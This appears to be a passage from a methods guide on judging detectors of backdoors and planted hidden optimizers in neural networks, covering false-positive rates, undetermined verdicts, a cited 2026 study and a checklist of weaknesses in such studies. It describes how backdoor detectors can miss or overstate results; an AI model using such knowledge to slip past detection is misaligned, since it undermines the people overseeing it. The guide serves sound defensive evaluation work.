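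The tester has to measure the second test's error rates on networks that set off the first. Multiplying the two tests' overall false-positive rates would be wrong if the same unusual benign networks tend to set off both. Measuring the second test's false-positive rate requires many benign controls, because only a few of them will reach that test. Even if the second test cleared all ten flagged stations, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate among such networks would be 26%.

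An undetermined verdict avoids forcing a decision on borderline scores. In the table, the detector raises an alarm above the stricter threshold, passes a network below the original one, and returns undetermined for scores in between. It passes only six controllers, as it did with the original threshold. But among 10,000 networks, it would leave 1,360 undetermined, of which 40 would be agents. Someone has to investigate these networks before anyone treats them as safe.

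Undetermined verdicts can also make a detector look better than it is. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested a backdoor detector on 48 benign networks. The detector abstained on 36 and raised false alarms on the other 12. Its false-positive rate is 25% if the abstentions count as networks tested, but 100% if they don't. A detector that always abstained would never raise a false alarm, so a study should report how many benign controls and how many planted optimizers its detector left undetermined.

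### Checklist for a finished study

| What to check | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| What the study counts as one result | It counts inputs or sessions from the same network as separate results |
| How many designs it includes | It has many seeds but only a few designs, and calculates its limits as if all the networks were independent |
| How the tester labelled the controls | She excluded networks after seeing which ones the detector flagged |
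| How similar the controls are to the planted optimizers | The controls compute each answer in one pass, while the planted optimizers iterate |
| Where the threshold came from | The tester chose it using networks in the final count, or tried several versions on them |
| Who knew the labels | The analyst knew which networks were benign before giving her verdicts |
| How the study reports false positives | It gives one pooled rate, or reports "no false alarms" without an upper limit |
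| Whether the detector distinguishes matched pairs | It flags both members of most pairs, or the study reports only the area under the ROC curve on easy controls |
| What the study says about the value of an alarm | It gives the share of correct alarms from a set in which half the networks were agents |
| How many planted optimizers the detector catches at the same threshold | The study gives a catch rate from another threshold, or leaves out optimizers that plan by inference |
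| What happened to undetermined networks | The study leaves them out of the totals or treats them as safe |
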